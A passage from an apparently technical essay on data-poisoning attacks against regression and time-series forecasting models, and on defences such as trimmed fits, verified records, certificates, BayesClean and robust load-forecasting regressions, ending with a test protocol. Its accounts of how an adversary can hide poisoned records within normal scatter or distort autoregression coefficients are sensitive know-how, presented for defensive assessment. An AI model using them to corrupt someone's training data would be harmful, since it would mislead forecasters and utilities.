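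ln(0.00001) / ln(1 − (1 − ε)^s)

If 20% of the records are corrupted, 22 subsets of four records are enough, but with 50 records per subset, about 807,000 subsets are needed, which Wen and colleagues estimate would take 807 seconds. Each subset needs at least one more record than there are predictors, and they found that results became stable only when the number of records per subset approached the square of the number of predictors.

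The Proda paper describes Proda's running time as logarithmic and TRIM's as exponential in the worst case. TRIM's worst case assumes that it visits every possible subset, but its average time in the paper's tables is 0.021 seconds. Proda's running time also grows exponentially with s. For the house data with all 275 columns, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁷ subsets. The researchers tested Proda on only the first three to eight columns of each data set, so their results provide little evidence about wide tables.

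### Adding a few verified records

All of these methods depend on having true records that conflict with the false ones. If an adversary corrupts every record in some region of the table, no true records remain there for comparison. A filter also cannot detect poisoning that leaves every residual unchanged, as in the tilted Lake Mendota series.

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, bring in outside information, in the form of a few records that an expert has verified. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest changes to the training responses that would make the refitted model agree with the verified records. It minimises the sum of

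- the refitted model's squared error on the verified records, weighted by the expert's confidence in them
- its squared error on the training records after the changes
- a penalty, γ, times the average absolute change.

As with LASSO, the penalty on absolute changes leaves most responses unchanged. DUTI starts with a large penalty weight γ and halves it repeatedly, flagging more records each time. An expert then checks the flagged records, starting with those flagged first.

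In the regression test, 100 records followed a sine curve with two peaks, and the researchers inverted the second peak by changing 24 responses. They then added three verified records, all on one side of the inverted peak. The 25 records DUTI ranked as most suspicious were spread across the whole peak, and its suggested corrections closely followed the true curve. Two simpler methods, one based on influence scores, flagged only records near the verified ones and missed half of the altered ones. The data were artificial, with a smooth curve and little noise, and I expect three verified records would help much less with real house prices.

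A model's predictions can differ from verified records even when the training data are correct. Zhang and colleagues show that DUTI flags correct records when the model is too simple for the true relationship, when the model overfits, or when the verified records lie where there are few training records. DUTI also corrects only responses, although they say that extending it to predictors would be straightforward.

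### Errors that no method can avoid

Suppose a table has 1,000 responses, of which 800 are 0, 100 are −30 and 100 are 30. The defender knows that an adversary added exactly 100 of them and wants to estimate the average of the true ones. That average is −3.3 if the adversary added the 30s and 3.3 if it added the −30s. The table is identical in both cases, so any method must be wrong by at least 3.3 in one of them. This minimum error would be the same for a table a thousand times larger with the same proportions.

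The true responses have a standard deviation, σ, of 9.4, so the unavoidable error is 0.35σ. More generally, if the defender knows only σ and the poisoning rate, the same construction gives an error of at least

σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε))

A defender who knows more about the true data can do better. If the true responses follow a normal curve, a rare group at 30 would be suspicious, so the adversary has to add records that could plausibly have come from the curve. Two normal curves with the same σ but slightly different averages mostly overlap. If the part that does not overlap is at most ε/(1 − ε) of either curve's area, the adversary can add records to samples from each so that the two mixtures are identical. The defender then can't tell which average is right, and any estimate will be off by at least half the distance between them for one of the two. For small ε, that minimum error is about 1.25εσ.

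| Poisoning rate | Unavoidable error if only σ is known | Unavoidable error with normal responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10σ | 0.013σ |
| 5% | 0.24σ | 0.07σ |
| 10% | 0.35σ | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.58σ | 0.32σ |

These limits hold when the adversary knows the true distribution and only adds records, and the defender has unlimited data but no verified records. They apply to a plain average, which is a regression without predictors. With predictors, σ is the standard deviation of the noise around the true line, and an adversary may cause larger errors by concentrating the poisoned records in one region, which raises the poisoning rate there. A defender with a few verified records may do better than these limits. In the example, confirming that one response of 30 is genuine would settle the question.

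For small ε, the first column and the error bound in SEVER's theorem both grow roughly as √ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that improving on √ε is probably impossible without stronger assumptions, and that methods that do improve on it either assume something like a normal distribution or need a lot of computation.

In the table, the unavoidable error for normal responses at a poisoning rate of 20% is 0.32σ, which adds about 10% to the MSE in the worst case. TRIM's MSE rose by at most 1% in its tests, probably partly because the attacks were not the worst possible for it.

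### Certificates for individual predictions

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can move a prediction beyond a stated limit, so it also covers attacks that nobody tried when testing the model. For OLS, the ranking of response weights described earlier provides such a certificate against an adversary who can change only responses, even in a large table.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median to provide certificates for almost any type of model. The defender divides the training records into separate blocks, fits one model to each block, and takes the median of the models' predictions. Adding or deleting a record affects only one block, so it can corrupt only one model.

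Suppose 90 of 101 models value a house at less than $300,000. The median stays below $300,000 as long as at least 51 models do, so an adversary can add or delete any 39 records without raising it to $300,000 or more. Overwriting a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may belong in a different block. The proof requires a fixed rule for assigning records to blocks and a fitting method that always gives the same model for the same data, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.

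Splitting the table into blocks leaves each model less data to learn from. At the finest split Hammoudeh and Lowd tested, the best achievable accuracy was up to 28% lower than for a model fitted to the whole table. They reduced the loss by letting blocks overlap and proving that some models can withstand the deletion of any one record. They also certified a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the median response of the most similar training records and doesn't need to split the data.

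The tests covered five regression data sets with about 2,600 to 308,000 records. A prediction counted as certified only if it was guaranteed to stay close to the true value, for instance within 15% of a house's price. On two of the smallest data sets, one of life expectancy and one of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the best ensemble certified half of the test predictions against changes to 1% of the training records (about 26). The nearest-neighbour method certified 30% of the Ames predictions against changes to 4%. The other predictions may also be safe, but they have no guarantee.

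The 1% result is limited because the best ensemble's proof covers only deletions. The proof is still useful against an adversary who only adds records. If deleting up to 26 records can't move a prediction outside the limits, then deleting up to 26 poisoned records can't either, so the clean model's prediction would also have been within the limits. The proof doesn't cover an adversary who overwrites or deletes true records.

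Sosnin and colleagues (February 2026) certify an ordinary model instead of an ensemble. They write the adversary's changes, every step of training and the final evaluation as a single mixed-integer problem. If the solver runs out of time before it finds the exact worst case, its upper limit on the damage is still valid.

The method currently handles only tiny models. The regression test used a linear model with 320 training records and ten predictors from a diabetes study. The adversary could change 50 responses by up to 0.5 each, and the solver found the attack that most increased the average training loss. That attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. The result proves the highest average training loss possible within those limits, but not how far predictions for new patients can move. On a classification task with 100 records, the solver could prove its answer optimal within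 an hour only when the adversary flipped five labels or fewer.

These certificates also depend on the random seed. They hold for one set of starting coefficients and one order of the training records, and they assume that each altered record keeps the original's position. An organisation that refits with a different seed would need a new certificate.

### Recording the assumptions

A defended model is only as safe as the assumptions behind its defence, so an assessor should write them down:

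| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | The assumed rate, whether it is a share of all records or of clean ones, and which sources could be false together |
| Permitted changes | Whether the adversary can add, overwrite or delete records, and the allowed range of predictors and responses |
| Fitting method | The threshold for Huber's method, or the number of records to keep and the number of random starts for a trimmed fit |
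| Verified records | How many there are, who checked them, and which parts of the table they cover |
| Evidence | The attacks tried and whether they targeted the defence, or the exact budget and limit in a certificate |

The poisoning rate matters most because nearly every method here depends on it. Wen and colleagues tested what happens when the defender gets it wrong, by attacking LASSO and running Proda with an assumed rate of 10% or 20%. The table gives the resulting MSE:

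| Data | Clean data | Assumed 10%, actual 4% | Assumed 10%, actual 12% | Assumed 10%, actual 20% | Assumed 20%, actual 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin doses | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Bike rentals | 0.015 | near 0 | 0.011 | 0.068 | near 0 |

When the actual poisoning rate was twice the assumed one, the MSE was about two to five times that of the clean data, which Wen and colleagues report was still better than with no defence. The same happens in the example with two poisoned records. If the defender assumes there is only one, the best trimmed fit drops the record at x = 9 and predicts 82 there. That is closer to the true 90 than the 63 from OLS, but the remaining poisoned record still lowers every prediction from x = 1 to x = 9.

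They therefore recommend assuming the highest realistic rate and describe longer running time as the main drawback. Their table doesn't show another drawback, because it reports error on the records that Proda kept, not on clean test data. Trimming lowers this error whether or not the model improves. If the data are clean and the errors are normally distributed, dropping the 20% of records with the largest residuals reduces the measured MSE to about 44% of its true value. An assessor who took that figure as the model's accuracy would expect much better predictions than the model makes.

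Assuming too high a rate also means discarding genuine records, and the ones that fit worst may be the most important. A utility that drops 20% of its days could lose the heatwaves if demand on those days rises faster than a straight line predicts. It would then forecast too little demand on hot days, which is the error the electricity seller in the earlier example wanted to cause.

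## Testing the fit against corruption made to look normal

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM against attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, and most of the poison ended up near the ends of the permitted range. Extreme records do the most damage to OLS but are also the easiest for a trimmed fit to remove, so testing only on them makes a defence look better than it is. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) describes this effect in simulated data, where increasing the size of the outliers makes the error of the plain average grow without limit but leaves that of the robust estimators unchanged. A tester can therefore make a robust method's advantage as large as they like by using larger outliers.

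### Four modest errors instead of one large one

An example dataset has ten true records at x = 1 and ten at x = 9, scattered around the line y = 10x. At each x value, the responses lie 1, 4, 7, 10 and 16 units above the line and the same distances below it. Because there are only two x values, the OLS line passes through the average response at each, so the clean model predicts 10 at x = 1 and 90 at x = 9.

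One false record at x = 9, 44 units below the line, lowers the average there by 44/11, or 4 units. Four false records 14 units below the line also lower it by 4 units (56/14), and the poisoned line is the same in both cases. But a range check would accept the four false responses, because they are all 76 and the true responses at x = 9 run from 74 to 106.

If the defender leaves out one record in the first case, the trimmed fit drops the false one and recovers y = 10x. If the defender leaves out four in the second case, the best trimmed fit keeps every false record. It drops the two highest true responses at x = 9, and the highest and lowest at x = 1. The 20 records it keeps have a total squared error of 1,044, compared with 1,688 for the 20 true ones. The prediction at x = 9 falls to 83.2, so trimming increases the error there from 4.0 units to 6.8. More random starts would not help, because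 this subset has the lowest squared error, which is TRIM's criterion for choosing records.

The table shows what happens when the four false records move further from the line.

| Distance of the four false records below the line | Error at x = 9 with no defence | Error at x = 9 with the best trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|
| No false records | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
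| 30 | 8.6 | 0 |

The trimmed fit's error is largest, about 11, when the false records are just under 23 units below the line. Beyond that distance the fit removes them all, so someone who tested it only at 30 units or more would conclude that it works perfectly.

### Weighing damage against detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues turn this sweep into an attack. Their adversary chooses the poisoned records that maximise

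λ × damage − (1 − λ) × risk of detection

Damage is the MSE of the refitted model on validation data, so the problem is still bilevel. The weight λ (α in the paper) runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the adversary ignores detection, as in the older attacks.

The risk term depends on how far a poisoned record lies from the clean line. If r is that distance and s is the standard deviation of the clean residuals, the risk for one record is

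(r − s)²(r + s)²

This is zero when the record is exactly one standard deviation above or below the line. It is s⁴ on the line itself, 9s⁴ at two standard deviations and 64s⁴ at three. The penalty therefore pulls the poison to the edge of the normal scatter, whereas a simpler penalty on distance would pull it onto the line, where it does no harm. For a batch of records, the formula averages each factor over the batch before multiplying, so the risk is zero only if all the records are one standard deviation from the line on the same side. A batch split evenly between the two sides at that distance has a risk of 4s⁴, so the formula gives a lower risk to the one-sided arrangement that distorted the trimmed fit above.

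A simplified version shows how λ affects the best distance between a poisoned record and the line. It has one poisoned record, which can lie up to 6s from the line, and damage grows with the square of that distance. When both terms are scaled to a maximum of 1, the best distance is 6s for any λ above about 0.67, 4.2s at λ = 0.5, 2.9s at 0.3 and 1.7s at 0.1.

The scaling is essential. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left it out of a synthetic example, the poisoned records went from far outliers at λ = 1 to ordinary-looking records at λ = 0.6, and lowering λ further changed little. A tester who left it out would not test the middle distances, where the trimmed fit in the table did worst.

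### Four data sets and three defences

The researchers ran the attack on four data sets, with the following training records and predictors:

| Data | Training records | Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Household appliances' energy use | 9,868 | 16 |

The adversary overwrote true records in batches until it controlled 45% of the table. The researchers attacked linear models on all four data sets and, on the loan and heart data, small neural networks with two hidden layers. They averaged the results over ten random splits and measured each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers test MSE compared with the undefended poisoned model. A negative gain means the owner would have done better without the defence. In the example with four false records 14 units below the line, trimming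 raises the MSE on the true records from 92 to 108, a gain of −17%.

At λ = 0.1, where the adversary cares mostly about concealment, most tests of TRIM, Huber's method and SEVER produced negative gains. Huber's method did badly at every level of concealment on all the data sets except appliances. Some defences failed at λ = 1, against the blatant attacks they were designed for. They helped at poisoning rates below about 15% and did harm above that. Without defences, the neural networks had larger errors than the linear models, and on the loan data the defences helped them less.

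Part of this failure comes from the settings. Because the attacks went up to 45%, the researchers had TRIM and SEVER reject 40% of the records at every poisoning rate. When the adversary controlled 7.5% of a table, these defences had to discard true records making up at least 32.5% of it. A stealthy attack at that rate does little damage, so losing that much good data could easily hurt the model more than removing the poisoned records helps it. The experiments are a fair test for an owner who sets the defence for the worst case, but they do not show how TRIM would have done with a rejection rate matched to the poisoning rate.

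In a separate synthetic test, the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned records, and it still missed some of them once the poisoning rate passed about 24%. They suspect that the line fitted to the poisoned data had by then moved so close to the poisoned records that the true records had larger errors. Carnerero Cano's doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (2024), uses the term "poisonability" for the number of poisoned records at which the poisoned and true records have equal average errors.

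That number can be quite small. With four false records 14 units below the line, the undefended model's mean squared error is 100 on the false records and 92 on the true ones. With five, a poisoning rate of 20%, it is 87 on the false records and 95 on the true ones. The false records now fit better on average than the true ones, although none is more than about one and a half standard deviations from the clean line.

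### Why TRIM's theorem still holds

TRIM's theorem limits the error of the best trimmed fit on most of the clean records, relative to the error of the clean model. It doesn't compare the fit with an undefended model. The example has 20 false records per 100 true ones, so under the theorem the MSE on 80% of the true records can rise by at most a factor of 1.25, from 84 to 105. The 16 true records that the trimmed fit keeps have an MSE of 52, well within the limit. The four it discards, which the theorem does not cover, have an MSE of 329.

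A trimmed fit could also stay within the theorem's limit and still raise the error several times as much as using no defence. Suppose the model is a plain average, and 30% of the records are false and lie one standard deviation above the true average. Without a defence, the average moves by 0.3 standard deviations and the MSE on clean data rises by 9%. At the same poisoning rate, the theorem permits a rise of 75% on the records it covers.

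In the four-data-set experiments the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it requires the defender to keep as many records as there are clean ones.

### Rejecting records by predictive uncertainty

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that does not need an assumed poisoning rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. The variance of a prediction at x is

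noise variance + xᵀΣx

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The method estimates the noise variance from the data. Poison that does not follow the true line tends to raise that estimate, which widens the band around each prediction and makes BayesClean less likely to reject true records.

BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers removed the flagged records too. In the example with four false records at 76, this stricter rule accepts responses from about 81 to 91 at x = 9. It removes all four false records and leaves true responses of 83, 86, 89 and 91, which average 87.25. The error is 2.8 units, compared with 4.0 for no defence and 6.8 for trimming.

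BayesClean achieves this improvement but also removes 12 of the 20 true records. If clean residuals follow a normal curve, a band of 0.5 standard deviations on each side contains only 38% of them. A table of 253 records, like the Boston one, would shrink to fewer than 100 even without an attack. An owner who could inspect the flagged records instead of deleting them would avoid much of this loss.

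Anyone implementing the method should also check its acceptance rule. The paper describes an interval around the prediction, but its pseudocode compares the absolute value of the response with the interval's upper end. As printed, the pseudocode would accept a response of 10 at x = 9.

In the tests, BayesClean roughly matched TRIM, SEVER and Proda against blatant attacks at low poisoning rates. It did better than most of the other defences once the rate exceeded 20% to 30%, including when the adversary tried to stay hidden. Its gain sometimes increased with the rate. For neural networks it was competitive in most cases, but some gains were negative. The attack's measure of risk did not include BayesClean's rule, so an adversary who knew about the defence might do more damage.

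DUTI, the method that relies on verified records, also did well on every data set except Boston. It had only eight verified records for Boston, too few on their own to determine the coefficients of a model with 13 predictors, compared with between 48 and 296 for the other data sets.

### An earlier warning from classification

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, had already seen something similar when they attacked classifiers that sort emails into spam and legitimate messages, or film reviews into positive and negative ones. They tested five ways of filtering out unusual records, each of which removed 5% of the training data. Even with these filters, adding three poisoned records per 100 clean ones raised the error from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

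Two techniques made this possible. The researchers placed the poisoned records close together so that a filter for isolated records would not flag them. They also chose a bad model that they wanted the defender to learn, then selected poisoned records that this model fits well. Once the defender's model had moved towards the bad one, its errors on the poisoned records were small, so a filter based on error did not remove them. Without the second technique, one of the attacks raised the email error to only 10% against that filter.

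The results don't carry over directly to regression. The email model had 5,116 predictors and 4,137 training records, so a few poisoned records had far more influence than they would in a table with thousands of records and 16 predictors. The attacks were also weaker on two image datasets, and the error-based filter regained some of its effectiveness when the defender used a loss or fitting algorithm the adversary hadn't expected. But Koh and colleagues had identified the problem with the earlier tests, which is that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security".

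### The price of concealment

An adversary who hides poison inside the normal scatter does less damage with each record. In the running example, one false record 44 units below the line lowers the undefended prediction by 4 units, while those 14 units below lower it by 1 unit each. It takes seven records 10 units below the line to lower the prediction by slightly more than 4 units. At 6 units below, a 4-unit drop takes 20 records, as many as there are true records in the table. Without a defence, no number of records 6 units below the line can lower the prediction by more than 6 units.

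Matching the effect of one extreme record takes even more normal-sized records when its predictors are extreme as well as its response. Leaving aside the intercept, multiplying a record's predictors and response by 10 multiplies its squared error by 100, so it takes 100 records of normal size to have the same effect.

The experimental results on the four data sets are consistent with this arithmetic. Without a defence, the test error fell as the adversary put more weight on concealment.

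An adversary with few records may be unable to shift the fit much if those records must look normal. If 5% of the records lie one standard deviation above a plain average, they move it by 0.05 standard deviations and raise the MSE by 0.25%, which is too little to notice or matter. The threat is more serious if one source supplies a large part of the table, or if the adversary can concentrate false records in one part of the data. For instance, if ten of 100 true records are hot days, adding five false hot days makes 33% of the hot-day records false, but less than 5% of all records.

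### A test protocol

These results suggest a test that an assessor can run on a copy of the training data, using a test set that the adversary could not have reached.

1. **Choose a range of poisoning rates.** Include zero, the share supplied by the largest single source, and the combined share of any sources that could fail together. Keep the defence's settings fixed throughout, since the owner will not know the true rate.
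2. **Choose a range of distances.** Place the poison one, two, three and five standard deviations of the clean residuals from the line, and then at the permitted limit. Put it all on one side, in the part of the table that affects the most important predictions, and repeat on the other side. Add an optimised attack at several values of λ if time allows.
3. **Fit the same poisoned tables without the defence.** For each table, compare test MSE and the signed shift in the important predictions.
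4. **Run the defence on the clean table.** Record how many true records it discards, which ones they are and how much the test MSE rises.

The wide range of poisoning rates guards against a known weakness in published tests. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors (hidden responses to planted patterns) in image classifiers, reports that researchers often choose low rates arbitrarily, which favours the defence. On images of handwritten digits, several defences worked at rates of 0.5% to 5%, but attacks succeeded more often at 20%. The review also found that many defences made the classifier less accurate when there was no attack.

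Statisticians have long varied the distance of outliers in this way. *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood* (2013) plots the error of several robust regressions against the size of the outliers, with 10% of the data contaminated, and compares the methods by their maximum error over all sizes. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) moves a group of 60 outliers step by step through 200 ordinary records. At every step, least trimmed squares, which TRIM approximates, had the highest bias and variance of the methods compared.

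With five non-zero rates, five distances and two directions, the grid has 50 poisoned tables. An ordinary linear regression refits in well under a second, so the test takes little computing time. The assessor should judge the defence by its worst result among attacks that are realistic for the model's data sources, not by its average. If the defence beats the undefended model only when the poison is extreme, a simple range check on the predictors and responses may give the same protection while discarding fewer true records.

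## Altered time series and the coefficients fitted to them

Shuffling the rows of the training table would not change the results of the tests in the previous section. Order matters in a time series because an autoregression uses each value as the response in one row and as a predictor in later rows. A single false value therefore creates a large residual in one row and high leverage in the next.

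### One spike

The simplest case is a first-order autoregression for a series that varies around zero, yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ. Least squares estimates its coefficient as

φ̂ = Σyₜyₜ₋₁ / Σyₜ₋₁²

For a series of 200 values with a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 0.8, the sum of squares in the estimate's denominator is about 200, and the sum of products of neighbouring values in its numerator is about 160. If an adversary replaces one value with 20, which is 20 standard deviations from the average, its square adds 400 to the denominator. In the numerator, the spike appears only in the products with its two neighbours, which are as likely to be negative as positive. If those two products are ignored, the estimate falls to 160/600, or about 0.27. A larger spike would push it closer to 0.

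An adversary who can see the series can also exploit the cross terms, which multiply the altered value by each of its neighbours. Suppose the true value and both neighbours are 1.5, and the adversary replaces the true value with −20. The two cross terms then subtract about 60 from the numerator, and the coefficient falls to 0.16.

A single spike matters less in a longer series. To halve the coefficient in a series of n values, the spike has to be about √n standard deviations high, which is 14 for 200 values but 132 for two years of hourly data. The effect of a fixed share of false values does not depend on the length of the series. If 5% of the values carry isolated errors of four standard deviations, with random signs, the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

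### Runs and ramps

Several false values in a row have a different effect, because they multiply each other. A run of k values of size A adds kA² to the bottom sum and (k − 1)A² to the top, so

φ̂ ≈ (200φ + (k − 1)A²) / (200 + kA²)

When k consecutive values in a series are set to A, the estimated lag-one autoregressive coefficient approaches (k − 1)/k as A grows. For example, ten consecutive values of 20 raise a coefficient of 0.3 to 3,660/4,200, or about 0.87. Five consecutive values of 20 would leave a coefficient of 0.8 unchanged, because (5 − 1)/5 is also 0.8, although they would be easy to see in a plot of the series.

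The same sums give the effect of other shapes:

| False values | Share of the series | Clean coefficient | Poisoned coefficient | Limit for very large values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 20, −20 | 1% | 0.8 | −0.24 | −0.5 |
| Ten values of 20 | 5% | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 | 5% | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The ramp in the last row does slightly more damage than the flat run, although it adds up to 120 instead of 200. It also has no sudden jump, so a check on the change from one value to the next is less likely to catch it. A ramp a quarter as high, which peaks at five standard deviations, still raises the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.53.

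These figures come from a model fitted without a constant. Including a constant changes the results for the single spike and the flat run by less than 0.01.

### What happens to the forecasts

The coefficient determines how long an unusual value affects the forecasts. With a coefficient of 0.8, a value of 2 today gives a forecast of 1.6 for tomorrow. Fitting the model to the series with the single spike lowers that forecast to 0.53. The poisoned model's forecasts return to the series average almost at once, so they are too low after high values and too high after low ones. The MSE of one-step forecasts on clean data rises from 0.36 to 0.64.

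The run of ten has the opposite effect. When the true coefficient is 0.3, a value of 2 should barely affect the forecast five steps ahead, but the poisoned model forecasts 1.0. Its one-step MSE is 1.24, compared with 0.91 for the clean model and 1 for always forecasting zero.

Neither attack changes the average forecast, so a utility that checked only whether its errors averaged zero would miss both. An adversary who wants forecasts to be wrong in one direction can still profit. The electricity seller in the earlier example wants low forecasts during heatwaves, and a lower coefficient makes forecasts too low whenever demand is already high.

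### False readings and real shocks

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of outlier in a series. An innovation outlier is an extreme shock to the process itself, while an additive outlier affects only the observation (*Robust estimators of AR models*, 1998). In the series with a coefficient of 0.8, a real shock of 20 is followed by values of about 16, 12.8 and 10.2. Each pair lies close to the true line, so the shock adds about 1,111 to the bottom sum and 889 to the top, and the estimate stays at 0.8. Least squares still converges on the true coefficient when such shocks occur. A false reading does so much harm because it has no effect on the values that follow it.

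Huber's loss limits the influence of a large residual, but it only partly protects the coefficient. With a common choice of threshold, the spike of 20 lowers the coefficient from 0.8 to about 0.70 instead of 0.27. However, the spike is also a predictor in the next row, where Huber's loss does not limit its leverage, so a spike of 1,000 would still reduce the coefficient almost to zero.

Denby and Martin addressed this in 1979 with generalised M-estimates, which give a row less weight if it has an extreme predictor or a large residual. Bustos (1982), in *General M-Estimates for Contaminated pth-Order Autoregressive Processes*, extended the theory to autoregressions with any number of past values. He proved that, under general conditions, a broad class of these estimates converge to a stable value as the series grows, and their errors become normally distributed.

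Downweighting contaminated rows becomes harder as the model uses more past values. If it uses 24, each row contains 25 values. If 5% of the values in the series are false and scattered at random, only 0.95²⁵ of the rows, or 28%, are entirely clean. A trimmed fit that could handle 5% false records would then have to handle 72% contaminated rows. If the same number of false values formed one block in a series of 1,000, they would contaminate only about 7% of the rows. A defender should therefore convert the share of false values into a share of contaminated rows before choosing how many rows to trim.

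### Past loads in a demand regression

Not every forecasting model uses past values as predictors. Most of the experiments on electricity demand, which the industry calls load, use a standard regression known as the vanilla model. It served as the benchmark in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012. In outline,

load = constant + trend + month + weekday × hour + f(temperature) + noise

The function f contains temperature, its square and its cube, with separate coefficients for each hour of the day and each month. This lets the model learn, for example, that heat raises demand more on a July afternoon than on an April night. The calendar categories expand the formula to almost 290 columns.

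Past loads appear only as responses, so each least squares forecast is a weighted sum of them with fixed weights. If an adversary raises a random 30% of the loads by 50%, the expected value of each recorded load is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15 times the true one. The expected forecast is therefore 15% above the clean model's at every hour and temperature, which is 1,500 MW for a day with a true peak of 10,000 MW.

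Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, write that forecasts that are too high lead to unnecessary spending on generation and infrastructure, and to losses on surplus electricity the company has bought. Forecasts that are too low can leave too little capacity in generation, transmission and distribution, which raises the risk of brownouts and blackouts. The usual measure of accuracy, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), does not distinguish between high and low forecasts, because it averages only the size of the errors as a percentage of the true load.

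How long the harm lasts depends on what the forecast is used for. As with the edited temperature archive, a utility that tracks its errors would soon notice if its day-ahead forecasts were 15% too high. But an error in a forecast of demand years ahead can affect investment before anyone can compare the forecast with actual demand.

### Experiments with corrupted load histories

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied randomly chosen past loads by factors drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. They then forecast a year ahead with linear regression, a neural network, support vector regression and fuzzy interaction regression. Support vector regression ignores residuals inside a tolerance band and penalises larger ones linearly rather than quadratically. Fuzzy regression gives its coefficients as ranges.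 Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by linear regression, and fuzzy regression was the least robust. All four failed once the attack was large enough.

In *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018), the same team then tried three robust regressions with the vanilla model's variables. Two were versions of iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), which fits the model, gives records with large residuals less weight, refits and repeats. The third was L1 regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals. All three did better than the four earlier models, and L1 did best.

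In a 2022 paper, Luo and colleagues compared these methods with a weighted version of support vector regression that they designed for corrupted data. They trained each model on hourly loads from 2005 and 2006, summed over 20 zones, and tested it on true loads from 2007. They repeated most of the attacks ten times with different random choices. The table gives the MAPE in per cent, with the expected shift in a least squares forecast calculated as above.

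| Change to past loads | Expected shift | Least squares | IRLS | L1 | Weighted support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 5% of loads raised by 200% on average | +10% | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 40% raised by 50% on average | +20% | 17.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 70% raised by 50% on average | +35% | 32.5 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| 40% lowered by exactly 50% | −20% | 20.9 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
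| All raised by 15% on average | +15% | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 11.3 |

The least squares errors follow the expected shifts closely. They are slightly smaller for upward shifts than for downward ones, which suggests that the clean model's forecasts for 2007 were 1% or 2% too low. One of the mildest attacks supports this, since raising all loads by an average of 2.5% lowered the least squares MAPE from 5.2% to 5.1%. A lower test error therefore does not prove that the training data are sound.

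IRLS handled 40% of loads being raised by 50% on average but barely helped when 40% were lowered by exactly 50%. This is probably because the raised loads were widely scattered. Their increases had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so only the true loads formed a dense group. Identical cuts form a second dense group, and the initial least squares line runs between the two, about 20% below the true loads and above the false ones by 30% of the true load. Neither group is then far enough from the line for IRLS to discard it.

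L1 regression behaves like a median and fits a line with half of all loads below it. When 40% of the loads are far too low, that half contains all the false loads but only a sixth of the true ones, so the line lies near the lower edge of the true loads. It still fits them much better than the least squares line does. Once more than half of the loads are false in the same direction, the L1 line lies among the false loads.

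The weighted method starts from an L1 fit and then gives the most weight to records with typical-sized residuals, rather than the smallest ones. This may explain how it recovers when the L1 line is 20% off. The true loads all lie at roughly the same distance from that line, so many of them get high weights.

No method helped much against the last attack in the table, which changed every load by a modest amount. The researchers suggest combining robust models with attack detection in such cases.

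### Treating false loads as rare errors

In *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, Song and Wang (2025) give each record an adjustable error term, z, in addition to ordinary noise. A nonzero z can account for a false response, but each one adds a penalty. The penalty divides the size of z by the record's residual, so accounting for a huge error adds little more penalty than accounting for a moderate one.

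Working out the best z for each record shows what this does to the fit. Below a threshold k, a record counts as in least squares. Above it, the loss is

k² − k⁴/(2r²)

where r is the residual. The loss never exceeds k², and the record's pull on the line falls with the cube of r. At twice the threshold, the pull is k/8, compared with k for Huber's loss and 2k for least squares.

Song and Wang tested a two-stage version on New England loads from eight zones and two larger regions, training on 2013 and 2014 and forecasting 2015. Without an attack, the two-stage version's average MAPE was about 4.1%, virtually the same as the vanilla model's. They then raised or lowered a random share of the loads, up to 80%, and report that the method makes forecasts substantially more robust. They plot the errors under attack but don't tabulate them, and the paper's conclusion is still an unfilled template,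 so I treat the result as preliminary.

Luo and colleagues attacked total New England load data for the same years by lowering 70% of the values by an average of 30%. The MAPE was 19.1% for least squares, 9.4% for L1 and 4.9% for their weighted method.

Song and Wang's method assumes that every false value has a larger error than any true one, and that only some of the records are false. A small change to every load breaks both assumptions.

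### How far random changes stand in for an adversary

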